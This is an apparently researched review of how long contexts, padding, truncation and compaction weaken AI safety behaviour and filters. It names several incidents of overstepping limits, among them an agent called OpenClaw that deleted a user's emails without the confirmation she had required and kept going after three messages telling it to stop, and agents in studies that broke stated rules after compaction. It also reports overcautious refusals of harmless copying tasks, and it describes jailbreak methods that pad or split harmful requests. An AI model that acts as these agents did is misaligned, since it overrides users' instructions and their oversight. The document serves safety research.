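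The test also has weaknesses as a measure of safety in long inputs. For the main results, Huang and colleagues removed the middle of any sample longer than 32,000 tokens, and the average sample was longer than that. This may have removed some of the harmful passages that the model was supposed to notice. When they raised the limit to 128,000 tokens, most models kept their gains, but Llama-3.1-8B's gain shrank to 1.4 points. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing a safe response from a list may be easier than writing one.

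### A benchmark called LongSafety

In February 2025, Lu and colleagues published a benchmark in which models write their answers. It has 1,543 cases averaging 5,424 words. Crowd workers collected documents on sensitive subjects from the web and wrote three instructions for each document, intended to draw an unsafe answer. The researchers kept the instruction most likely to succeed.

Each of 16 models answered the instruction twice, once with it placed before the document and once after, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. For comparison, the models also answered the instruction without the document. Every model was safe less often with the document, and only the two Claude 3.5 models were still safe in more than 55 per cent of cases.

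The comparison exaggerates the drop, because a model had to be safe twice with the document and only once without it. If its chance of a safe answer stayed at p and the two answers were independent, it would pass both times with probability p². The third column below shows this figure:

| Model | Safe without document | Expected from two independent answers | Safe with document, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
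| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 81% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 88% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 59% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 54% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56% | 31% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 55% | 13% |

Two answers to the same instruction will usually be more alike than independent ones, so the scoring rule probably explains less than the third column suggests. It could still account for most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B, but it can't account for the 61-point drop for Llama-3.1-8B.

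Some instructions also make little sense without a document. A model told to "Rewrite the article" but given no article may give a safe answer only because it has nothing to rewrite. Rewriting and summarising make up 23 per cent of the cases, so this could raise the short-input rates noticeably.

Lu and colleagues estimate that their judge, which combines three GPT-4o mini agents, is right 92 per cent of the time. They left out the agent that summarises the document when judging short inputs, so the judge differed slightly between short and long inputs.

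A short safety instruction recovered much of the loss. Lu and colleagues tried two, and the stronger one raised the safety rate on long inputs from 40 to 95 per cent for GPT-4o and from 13 to 84 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models could therefore still recognise most of the harmful instructions in a long input, but they often failed to act on that recognition without a reminder. The results don't show how many harmless requests the models would decline with the same instruction.

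### Length or relevance

Lu and colleagues then ran two controlled tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models. In one, they replaced the document in each of 400 cases with random words or an unrelated document of the same length. All four models were least safe with the original, relevant document. The kind of text made a clear difference for the GPT-4o models but much less for the Llama models.

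The other test varied the length. It used 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words:

1. Divide each document into paragraphs of 100 words.
2. Have GPT-4o mini score how relevant each paragraph is to the case's safety topic.
3. Build shorter versions from the highest-scoring paragraphs.
4. Give the model the same instruction with versions of different lengths.

The Llama models became steadily less safe as the document grew. Adding a 500-word document made the GPT-4o models much less safe, but longer documents made little further difference. Lu and colleagues suggest that relevance matters more than length for the GPT-4o models, since the 500-word version already contains the most relevant paragraphs.

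This is a reasonable reading for GPT-4o. For Llama, the length test alone is ambiguous because longer versions also contain more material on the harmful topic. The replacement test makes length the more likely cause, since random words affected the Llama models nearly as much as relevant text did. Together, these results are the best evidence from this period that length itself can weaken safety, but they cover only one model family and documents of a few thousand words.

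### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

Neither LongSafety work studied the long, personal conversations that many people have with chatbots. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, OpenAI said, ChatGPT could correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

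OpenAI's statement is important evidence because the company can see how its product behaves in use and had little reason to exaggerate the fault. But it gave no failure rate and no length at which the decline begins. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described a new test set of long conversations based on real situations, and estimated that the company's latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in longer conversations. Because OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to go wrong, this figure doesn't translate into a failure rate for ordinary use.

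A long conversation can also change the right answer to a question. A question that would be harmless in a first message may be a warning sign after an hour of talk about despair. A model can fail because its training has less influence late in the conversation, or because it doesn't connect the question with what the user wrote earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later work on the second problem, aimed at recognising risk that emerges gradually.

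### Length, harmful content and turns

In many-shot prompts, such as those Ackerman and Panickssery tested, each example adds length, another unsafe reply and another invented turn. The LongSafety benchmark uses a single user turn, but most of its documents concern the same harmful subject as the instruction. In real conversations, length, harmful content and the number of turns can all change at once, along with the user's state of mind.

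Ackerman and Panickssery found that four examples were enough to raise the rate of insults from 2 to 42 per cent, so an unsafe pattern can take hold while the prompt is still short. When they tested long prompts in which the assistant had refused earlier harmful requests, neither the original model nor the trained one gave a clearly inappropriate reply. On this model, many turns and many harmful requests did not cause the failure unless the examples also showed the assistant complying.

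However, those refusals also act as examples, so in-context learning should make a model more likely to refuse after reading dozens of them. This could hide any weakening of safety behaviour caused by length. Neutral text of the same length would not have this effect.

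## Separating the effects of length, content and position

Padding lets a tester lengthen an input without adding unsafe examples or further requests. The tester can keep the request the same and change the amount of padding, the kind of padding and the position of the request one at a time. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) varied all three in tests of agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a search engine or an email program.

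### Padding agent tasks

Hadeliya and colleagues took their tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, so the agents sent no real emails or posts. Its public test set has 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation, each in four versions. They used the easiest version, which lists the steps and names the first tool to call, so that a failure was more likely to be due to the padding than to the task. They recorded how often each agent refused and how much of the task it completed, and ran harmless tasks for comparison.

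They used four kinds of padding:

- random tokens
- fiction that had nothing to do with the task
- encyclopedia and textbook passages on a related subject
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them.

The padding came either before the task description or after it, and ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, with one run at 800,000. These are the results for random tokens placed after the task:

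| Model | Stated context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | About 5% without padding, nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | About 80% without padding, 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high at every length up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, no longer tests |
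| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Slightly lower up to 50,000 tokens, higher near the limit | Fell by 10 points |

Grok has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. The rate at 200,000 tokens is about 10 per cent in the abstract, but according to the results section it halved, which would make it 40 per cent. Either would be a large drop, but only the direction of the change can be quoted reliably.

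With 44 tasks, a refusal rate of 40 per cent has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Chance can't explain a rise from 5 to 40 per cent, but it could explain many of the smaller differences between lengths, and even more of the differences between categories, which have only five or six tasks each. The rise also didn't continue, as GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its ability to do the tasks kept falling.

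On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest when the padding was fiction, followed by related passages, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Some of those descriptions were of harmful tasks, so they were not neutral filler. Grok showed no such pattern, perhaps because it refused so often. Both models lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task, which put the task description next to the point where the agent started work.

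### Telling refusals from lost ability

Grok's scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. By 200,000 tokens it could complete almost nothing, so it did less harm even though its refusal rate had fallen from 80 per cent.

For GPT-4.1-nano, the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each change contributed. Its score on harmless tasks halved. The share of harmful tasks that it did not refuse fell from about 95 to 60 per cent. If the two changes were independent, its score on harmful tasks should have fallen to this fraction of its starting value:

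```
0.5 × (0.60 / 0.95) ≈ 0.32
```

Hadeliya and colleagues report a threefold decrease, which agrees. Lost ability therefore seems to explain slightly more of the decrease than refusals do. This estimate is approximate because an agent could earn part of the score before refusing.

Some of the refusals may also have had nothing to do with harm, as Hadeliya and colleagues suspect. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, supports this. When asked to copy out a long run of repeated words, GPT-4.1 refused about 2.6 per cent of requests and Claude Opus 4 about 2.9 per cent. GPT-4.1's refusals typically began at around 2,500 words. In one refusal, Claude Opus 4 mentioned the risk of reproducing copyrighted text, although the text was "San Francisco" repeated, with one "sf" among the copies.

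A padding test therefore needs to measure the refusal rate on matched harmless tasks at every length. If refusals rose from 5 to 40 per cent on harmful tasks and from 0 to 35 per cent on harmless ones, the model would have become more likely to refuse in general without getting better at telling the two apart.

Software around a model can also block requests. Hadeliya and colleagues reached three of their four models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other providers, and could not separate the effects of providers' safety filters from the models' own behaviour. Chroma dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo from the copying test because a content filter blocked 60 per cent of its attempts.

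Input length also affects safety filters. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed harmful passages inside harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 safety classifiers, counting strict and lenient settings separately. On average, the classifiers caught 76 per cent of the harmful passages in inputs of 256 words and 25 per cent in inputs of about 32,800 words. One classifier's detection rate fell from 86 per cent to almost zero, while another's fell only from 84 to 69 per cent. Four classifiers also began to produce invalid verdicts, in one case for 40 per cent of the longest inputs. A provider that blocked every input with an invalid verdict would appear to refuse more as inputs grew, and one that ignored invalid verdicts would appear to refuse less, even if the model behind the filter had not changed.

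DeepSeek's result has a different problem. Hadeliya and colleagues report it at 200,000 tokens but list the model's window as 128,000. According to their appendix, padding stopped at a model's maximum when that was below 200,000, which would rule out a test at that length. They also recounted the random padding with DeepSeek's own tokenizer, but this doesn't resolve the conflict, because the text would fit only if that tokenizer produced at least 36 per cent fewer tokens. Either the longest test was shorter than its label, or the input exceeded the limit and some software dropped part of it. A second appendix describes DeepSeek's refusal rate as fairly stable, mostly between 10 and 20 per cent, which on 44 tasks is a range of about four tasks. The reported jump near the limit is therefore weak evidence.

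Three smaller choices limit comparisons between the models. Hadeliya and colleagues used the same random text for every model, so an accidental feature of that text could have affected the results. GPT-4.1-nano judged its own refusals. GPT-5 had a different judge with stricter instructions, because it often refused by offering a harmless alternative, and the usual judge missed these refusals.

The refusal rate also doesn't show when the agent refused. In a small share of cases, the agent called at least one tool before it declined, and this share grew with context length, especially for Grok. A late refusal is usually more serious for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent may already have run a search or changed a file.

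### Harmless padding and the place of the request

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) padded 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with harmless passages on a related subject. The models had to write an answer and needed no tools. The attack success rate rose from 24 to 59 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 24 to 43 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. On Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose from 23 to 29 per cent, a difference of about five requests.

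Mistral-7B, by contrast, refused less often as the padding grew, yet its attack success rate fell from 58 to 54.5 per cent. Shah and colleagues could detect both trends because they measured refusals and harmful answers separately. They conclude that Mistral's safety behaviour weakened while it also became worse at answering, so the two changes roughly cancelled out in the attack success rate.

They describe length as a primary cause of weaker safety. Their own control experiment makes this doubtful, because on Llama-3.1-8B unrelated web-page code had much less effect than related passages. In the LongSafety benchmark, however, Lu and colleagues had found that random words affected Llama 3.1 models nearly as much as relevant documents did. The studies used different filler, requests and judges, so the disagreement may not be about length, but it is a reason not to treat "harmless padding"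 as a single condition.

In a separate test, Shah and colleagues varied the position of the request within inputs of 20,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B refused least often and gave harmful answers most often when the request came first. As the request moved towards the end, the model steadily refused more and gave fewer harmful answers. Qwen2.5-7B also gave harmful answers most often when the request came first. With the request in the middle, it refused least often but also gave the fewest harmful answers, apparently because it often overlooked the request. Shah and colleagues suggest that applications which handle long documents should put the user's request after the document.

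In the two padding studies, long padding made agents complete fewer harmful tasks but made chat models give more harmful answers. An agent needs several correct tool calls in a row, so a loss of ability shows sooner than it does in a written answer. The position test on chat models also used inputs of only 20,000 tokens, while most of the agent tests went up to 200,000. Moderate padding may weaken refusals before it reduces ability much, and heavy padding may damage both. No study has yet tested the same models and tasks across the whole range of lengths.

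### Requests that a model has to infer

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) kept the harmful aim constant and varied how openly the input expressed it. The study tested 15 models on 100 requests, with no padding and with 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from old books. The input contained either the whole request or two, three or four incomplete fragments from which the model had to work it out.

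The table shows the share of safe answers for some of the models. The last three columns are averages over the three ways of splitting a request.

| Model | Stated in full, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no padding | Inferred, 16,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
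| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 | 95% | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Without padding, every model responded safely to every request stated in full. Splitting the requests, still without padding, lowered average safety by 45 points. Adding padding lowered it by another 13 points, and nearly all of that drop occurred by 16,000 tokens. For most of these models, the form of the request mattered more than the length of the input. GPT-oss-120b was an exception, and Qwen3-Next-80B became safer with padding.

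Fu and colleagues also checked whether models had lost the ability to combine the fragments, using harmless aims split in the same way. GPT-oss-20b worked out at least 95 per cent of these at every length. At 64,000 tokens, it responded safely to the harmful versions only 40 to 53 per cent of the time. It could evidently still combine the fragments, but it often failed to refuse the harmful request they formed.

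The near-perfect results for requests stated in full should be read with more caution, because an answer counted as safe unless it fully carried out the request. A model that overlooked the request therefore also passed. At 64,000 tokens, 99 per cent of GPT-oss-20b's answers counted as safe, but its accuracy on harmless requests stated in full fell to 75 per cent. Some of the safe answers may therefore have come from the model not finding the request.

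Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before it answers, changed the size of the length effect. On the split requests, increasing the padding from zero to 64,000 tokens lowered GPT-oss-120b's safety rate from 72 to 12 per cent at low effort and from 92 to 63 per cent at high effort. A safety result for a long input is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports this setting.

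### Lost in the middle and context rot

One proposed cause is that models recall the middle of an input poorly. Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models often used information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". A model with this weakness could overlook a safety instruction, or a sign of harmful intent, simply because of its position.

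Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour with a request in the middle fits this account, but most of the newer evidence doesn't. Fu and colleagues moved their fragments around and found little sign of the effect. Chroma hid a sentence at 11 positions in a long text, asked a question about it, and found that position made no notable difference. In both tests the model mainly had to find something, so position may still matter for instructions that a model has to follow throughout a task.

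Chroma kept each question and answer sentence fixed, varied only the amount of surrounding text, and found that accuracy fell as the text grew, a decline it calls context rot. Accuracy fell faster when the text included wrong sentences that resembled the answer. In a test on chat histories, models did much better with the 300 or so relevant tokens than with the full history of about 113,000. All 18 models also found the answer sentence more easily when Chroma shuffled the sentences around it. Chroma has no firm explanation for this.

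Chroma sells a database for selecting the text that goes into a prompt, so it benefits if customers believe long prompts work badly. But it has published its code, and others have found the same general pattern. *Needle Threading* (2024) reports that most models retrieved information reliably only at lengths far below their advertised limits. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, cites evidence that a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters used only about 64,000 tokens of its 128,000-token window effectively.

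*Context Is What You Need* (Paulsen, 2025) calls this practical limit the maximum effective context window, the longest input a model can take for a given kind of problem before its accuracy measurably declines. Paulsen gave 11 models lists of people and the objects they owned, then asked for one person's total, the total for a colour or object, the overall total, or a sorted list. Most models had become much less accurate by 1,000 tokens, and some effective windows were 99 per cent smaller than the advertised ones.

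Those figures are alarming mainly because three of the four tasks became harder as the lists grew. Adding up 100 numbers is harder than adding up ten, however short the text. Paulsen found that the effective window changed with the type of problem, so the window is better read as a limit for one model on one task than as a property of the model. A safety test would need its own measurement, since a model may still find a fact at a length where it no longer follows an instruction, or the reverse.

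### Diluted attention

Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token influences the next step. The weights always add up to one, so every additional token competes for a share. Suppose that a passage has k tokens, the rest of the input has n, and each token of the passage gets a times as much weight as each of the others. The passage's share of the attention is then

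```
share = k × a / (k × a + n)
```

With k = 50 and a = 100, the passage gets 83 per cent of the attention when there are 1,000 other tokens and about 5 per cent when there are 100,000. A real model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and it can learn to favour important passages more strongly. The formula shows only why a longer input can weaken the influence of an unchanged passage.

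To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues filled some of their classifiers' inputs entirely with copies of the harmful passage. These inputs were as long as the others but contained no harmless text. Over the full range of lengths, detection fell from 85 to 68 per cent in these inputs and from 76 to 25 per cent in those filled with harmless text. Dilution therefore explains most of the loss. But the repeated copies gave a classifier many chances to detect the harm, so the smaller fall may understate the effect of length alone.

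They also measured attention directly in six classifiers. The share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs. Increasing the weight that certain heads gave to the passage raised detection by up to six points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had no benefit. This shows that attention is part of the cause, but the small gain leaves much of the loss unexplained.

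All of this evidence comes from classifiers. Shah and colleagues propose a similar explanation for refusals, in which related padding draws attention away from the request and unrelated padding doesn't. They did not measure attention in that experiment, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Position encoding and training examples

Dilution alone can't explain why the request's position matters. Moving 50,000 tokens of padding from after a request to before it changes only the distance between the request and the reply. The input's length and the request's share of it stay the same. Hadeliya et al. and Shah et al. both found that this distance affected behaviour.

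Position encoding could be responsible. Many models represent the order of tokens with rotary position embedding, which rotates the numbers representing each token by an angle that depends on its position. When attention compares two tokens, the result then depends on how far apart they are. If related tokens were rarely 100,000 positions apart in the training data, the model was trained on few comparisons at that distance. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the effect of padding placed after a task. They could not test it by changing the encoding, because they used only models behind commercial interfaces.

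A shortage of long safety examples would have a similar effect. Shah and colleagues point out that in safety training a refusal normally comes right after the request. A request separated from the reply by thousands of tokens is unlike those examples, and moving it to the end makes the input resemble them again.

The best support for this explanation is that Huang and colleagues got a larger gain when they kept the long documents in their LongSafety training set. Their experiment doesn't show whether the long examples helped because they improved the model's use of distant positions, redirected its attention or taught it that its rules still apply after a long document.

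### Length or the number of steps

Agents have an additional problem, because a longer session usually means more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. If every step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. At 95 per cent per step, an agent completes 60 per cent of ten-step tasks and 8 per cent of 50-step tasks, even if context length has no effect.

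Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of context length from that of the number of steps. Nine models followed a series of operations, such as updates to account balances. They received the operations one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history, or all in one prompt. Success fell as the number of operations increased in all three conditions, and fell fastest with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not context length, causes the decline.

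The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Shortening the history also removed the model's record of its own earlier work, and the single prompt still grew longer with more operations. A clearer test would keep the number of operations constant and add neutral padding. The results do show that cutting the history to save space can make an agent less reliable.

Other evidence suggests that the amount of text isn't the only cause. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that went badly off course, but these failures weren't clearly related to how full the context window was. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that web agents' success rate fell from 40–50 per cent to below 10 per cent when the same task was part of a longer history.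 The agents mainly lost track of their objective and repeated themselves, even though the necessary information was still in the window.

The same reasoning applies to safety rules. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied agents that broke a constraint stated many turns earlier, although no one was trying to make them do so. This happened at a rate of 11.5 per cent with GPT-5.5. Their theoretical result concerns the hazard, meaning the probability that an agent breaks the rule at a given step if it hasn't broken it before. Calling the hazard at step t h(t), the chance of no violation in N steps is

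```
(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(N))  ≤  e^−(h(1) + h(2) + … + h(N))
```

If the sum of the hazards grows without limit, the right-hand side approaches zero and a violation is almost certain in the long run. This is true of any constant hazard, however small. In a session of 50 steps, a hazard of 0.24 per cent per step would produce a violation rate of 11.5 per cent. To show that a rule becomes less effective with distance, a tester has to find that the hazard rises during the session, or that it falls when the agent sees the rule again just before it acts.

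Tests with more turns mix several effects in the same way. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated attacker talked to an agent in 180 scenarios, and raising the limit from four turns to ten increased the share with an unsafe outcome from 43 to 49 per cent, or by 11 scenarios. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 5 per cent with one turn to 22 per cent over the full conversation, but only to 11 per cent when the attacker could not see the agent's replies. About a third of the increase therefore came with the additional turns, and the rest came from the attacker's ability to adapt. The newer models in that comparison had much lower rates against the adaptive attacker, at 4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

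A rule can be enforced without relying on the model to use information from earlier in a long context. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm whose controlling agent receives information about an obstacle early in a conversation that grows to tens of thousands of tokens. The system stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks each planned route against it before the arm moves.

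## What systems do when the context window is full

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software around the model has to reject the request, truncate it or compact the history into a summary. Truncation or compaction can remove a rule from the input, which is a simpler failure than weak recall. Storing the rule outside the conversation guards against both failures.

Rejection is easy to notice and produces no unsafe answer, but it can stop a service in the middle of a task. With truncation, the service keeps running and the model answers fluently from the remaining text. Compaction usually keeps the task on course, which makes it harder to notice when the summary has left out a rule.

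The limit depends on the software as well as the model. According to the AWS article *Context window overflow*, an application's window is often smaller than the model's own because of server settings or limits the developer has chosen. In the forum thread *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a developer reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's automatic truncation cut any input above about 75,000 tokens to around 72,000, although the models could take far more. If this one user's observation is right, a boundary test at the advertised limit would have missed the point where truncation began.

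### What the providers document

The table below draws on the reference pages for OpenAI's programming libraries, Anthropic's *Context windows* and an earlier edition of that page, and the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

| Interface | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Responses API, default setting | Returns an error |
| OpenAI's Responses API, automatic truncation | Drops items from the beginning of the conversation |
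| Claude models before Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Dropped text without a warning |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later models before Claude 4.5 | Returns an error if the input and the maximum answer length together exceed the window |
| Claude 4.5 and later models | Accepts such a request, but stops the answer when the window is full |
| Claude Code | Retries a rejected request with a lower maximum answer length, and compacts the history if that doesn't help |

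CloudBase's *Context Management* describes the same two settings as OpenAI's for a cloud service run by Tencent, also with an error as the default.

These behaviours change over time. Claude models went from truncating silently to returning an error to shortening the answer. OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, an earlier document, describes automatic truncation as dropping items from the middle of the conversation instead of the beginning. A test result for an oversized input is therefore hard to interpret without the date, model version and truncation setting.

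A safety test can misjudge an answer that was cut short because the context window filled up. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, the input has 199,600 and the developer allows an answer of up to 1,000. An earlier Claude model returns an error. A newer one starts to answer and stops after 400 tokens, with a code that gives the reason. A judge that reads only the text may rate the answer as too harmful if the model was about to decline or add a warning, or as too safe if the harmful part was still to come. Testers should record the code and score these answers separately.

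Users often can't tell how close they are to the limit. In the forum thread *Responses API*, a developer reports frequent context window errors, although the system message had only 7,000 characters and the users' messages were short. The developer suspects the file search results or the conversation history, both of which OpenAI's servers add to the input.

### How a system message can fall out of the window

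Some chat services use a sliding window, which drops the oldest text to make room for new text. Take the cookery service again, with a window of 8,000 tokens, a system message of 500 and exchanges of 300 tokens each. If the software treats the system message like any other text, the window fills up as follows:

| Exchanges so far | Total tokens | Tokens dropped | Left of the system message |
|---|---|---|---|
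| 25 | 8,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 26 | 8,300 | 300 | 200 |
| 27 | 8,600 | 600 | 0 |

Within two exchanges, the whole system message is gone, along with the first 100 tokens of the conversation. Software that removes entire messages instead of single tokens would drop the whole system message at the 26th exchange. Removing single tokens can be worse, because it may leave part of a rule. For example, removing the first two words of "Do not recommend dishes with raw eggs" reverses the instruction.

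Losing the system message may not have a visible effect straight away. If the message told the assistant to answer in French, the window still contains many answers in French, and the model will probably continue the pattern. But if a rule hasn't come up yet, the window contains no examples of it for the model to follow. A tester who checks only the language of the answers could therefore wrongly conclude that the system message is still there.

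AWS works through a similar count with a 20-token window and shows that the answer also takes up space, so a model can push out its own instructions while writing. The article describes this as how context windows work in general, but interfaces that return an error don't behave this way. Some sliding windows also protect the system message. OpenAI's Realtime API, which handles spoken conversations, has a setting for the share of "post-instruction" tokens to keep. Someone replying in the forum thread *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?* takes this to mean that the system message stays and only later text is removed.

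Safety filters have their own context windows, and an input filter with a shorter window than the model's processes only part of a long input.

### An answer without the missing text

The University of New Mexico's teaching page *The context window* (2026) shows what truncation looks like to a user. It describes a test of Qwen3 14B, an open model, run on a local computer with a program that lets the user choose the window size. The model was given a six-part poem of 5,215 tokens and asked to summarize each part in one sentence.

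With a window of 8,192 tokens, the summaries were accurate. With 4,096 tokens, the model attributed much of the material to the wrong part of the poem, typically one part too early. With 2,048 tokens, it still produced six plausible summaries, but they were mostly invented. The answers showed that the software had cut the beginning of the poem, rather than the end as expected.

The lengths of the parts explain the shift. The last 4,096 tokens of the poem contain parts three to six in full and only the final 253 tokens of part two. A model that mistakes this fragment for part one will call part three "part two", part four "part three", and so on. The last 2,048 tokens contain little more than parts four to six, and the question and answer take up some of that space. The model did not mention that anything was missing at either context size.

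*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists truncation among 15 ways applications built on language models fail. After truncation, the system behaves as if the earlier instructions had never existed, and it gives no sign of failure because the model has no record of the missing text. Vinay classes such breakdowns as failures of the system, not of the model. If a model breaks a rule that the software removed, a safety test therefore does not measure how well the model follows rules.

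The doubtful DeepSeek result in Hadeliya and colleagues' padding study could be an example. If the input exceeded the window and the software cut it from the front, the task would have been lost first because it came before the padding. A tester can check for truncation by comparing the number of tokens sent with the number the service reports, and by asking about harmless details placed at the beginning, middle and end of the input.

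### Compaction and a deleted inbox

For long conversations, Anthropic recommends compaction on its own servers, and OpenAI's *Compact a response* describes an equivalent service. A language model usually writes the summary when the window is 90 to 95 per cent full, but in some systems the model can choose to write it earlier.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety research at Meta, told an AI agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her inbox, but it began rapidly deleting her emails (Fortune, 2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

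Yue said the instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction in the process. The software developer Simon Willison quoted her explanation on his blog.

The explanation is plausible, but it comes from Yue, who wasn't sure it was complete. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says that she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but may have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes the claim that the instruction was lost to Yue. A screenshot on Willison's blog shows that the agent carried on after she sent three new messages telling it to stop, which compaction doesn't explain.

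Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tried to reproduce the case. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the user then sent a short message such as "continue". The agent never deleted anything before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

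The user sent the message to continue only after compaction, so the message may account for some of the difference. Comparing the compacted sessions with each other avoids this problem, because the user sent the message in all of them. The summary kept the user's instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8 per cent). The summary lost the instruction in the other 75, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 per cent).

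Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One likely reason some deletions continued is that a summary can change the task as well as omit the rule. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the user had asked for suggestions, but according to the summary the task was to delete promotional and spam emails.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

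*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) uses nine tasks to measure how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Some harmless work follows, then a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. The agent responds with a single tool call. The oracle is a program that checks this call, for example by looking at the recipient's address, so no judge is needed.

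Chen ran each of seven models 27 times in each condition. The table shows how often they broke the rule:

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After compaction | Rule pinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
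| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

In the last column, the software kept a separate copy of the rule and inserted it again after compaction, which Chen calls pinning.

DeepSeek broke the rule in 16 of 27 sessions after compaction and in 10 of 27 with no rule. Chen suggests on this basis that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the difference could be due to chance. Across all seven models, agents were safer after compaction than with no rule.

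The average also combines two different groups of tasks. Five rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write in English, and violations of these rose from zero to 50 per cent. The other four covered actions that models often decline anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number, and violations rose by only 6 points. Compaction therefore mainly affects rules that exist only in the conversation and does little damage to refusals that come from training. A benchmark that tests only well-known harms would detect little of this effect.

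Chen's best evidence that the missing rule causes the violations comes from edited summaries. With a summary that left the rule out, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 per cent of sessions. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate fell to zero. The rate was also zero with the full history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone did not cause the violations. However, that history is short, and the test doesn't show what would happen at 100,000 tokens.

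In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and another continued the task. The figures are violation rates for the five company policies, with 15 sessions per combination:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

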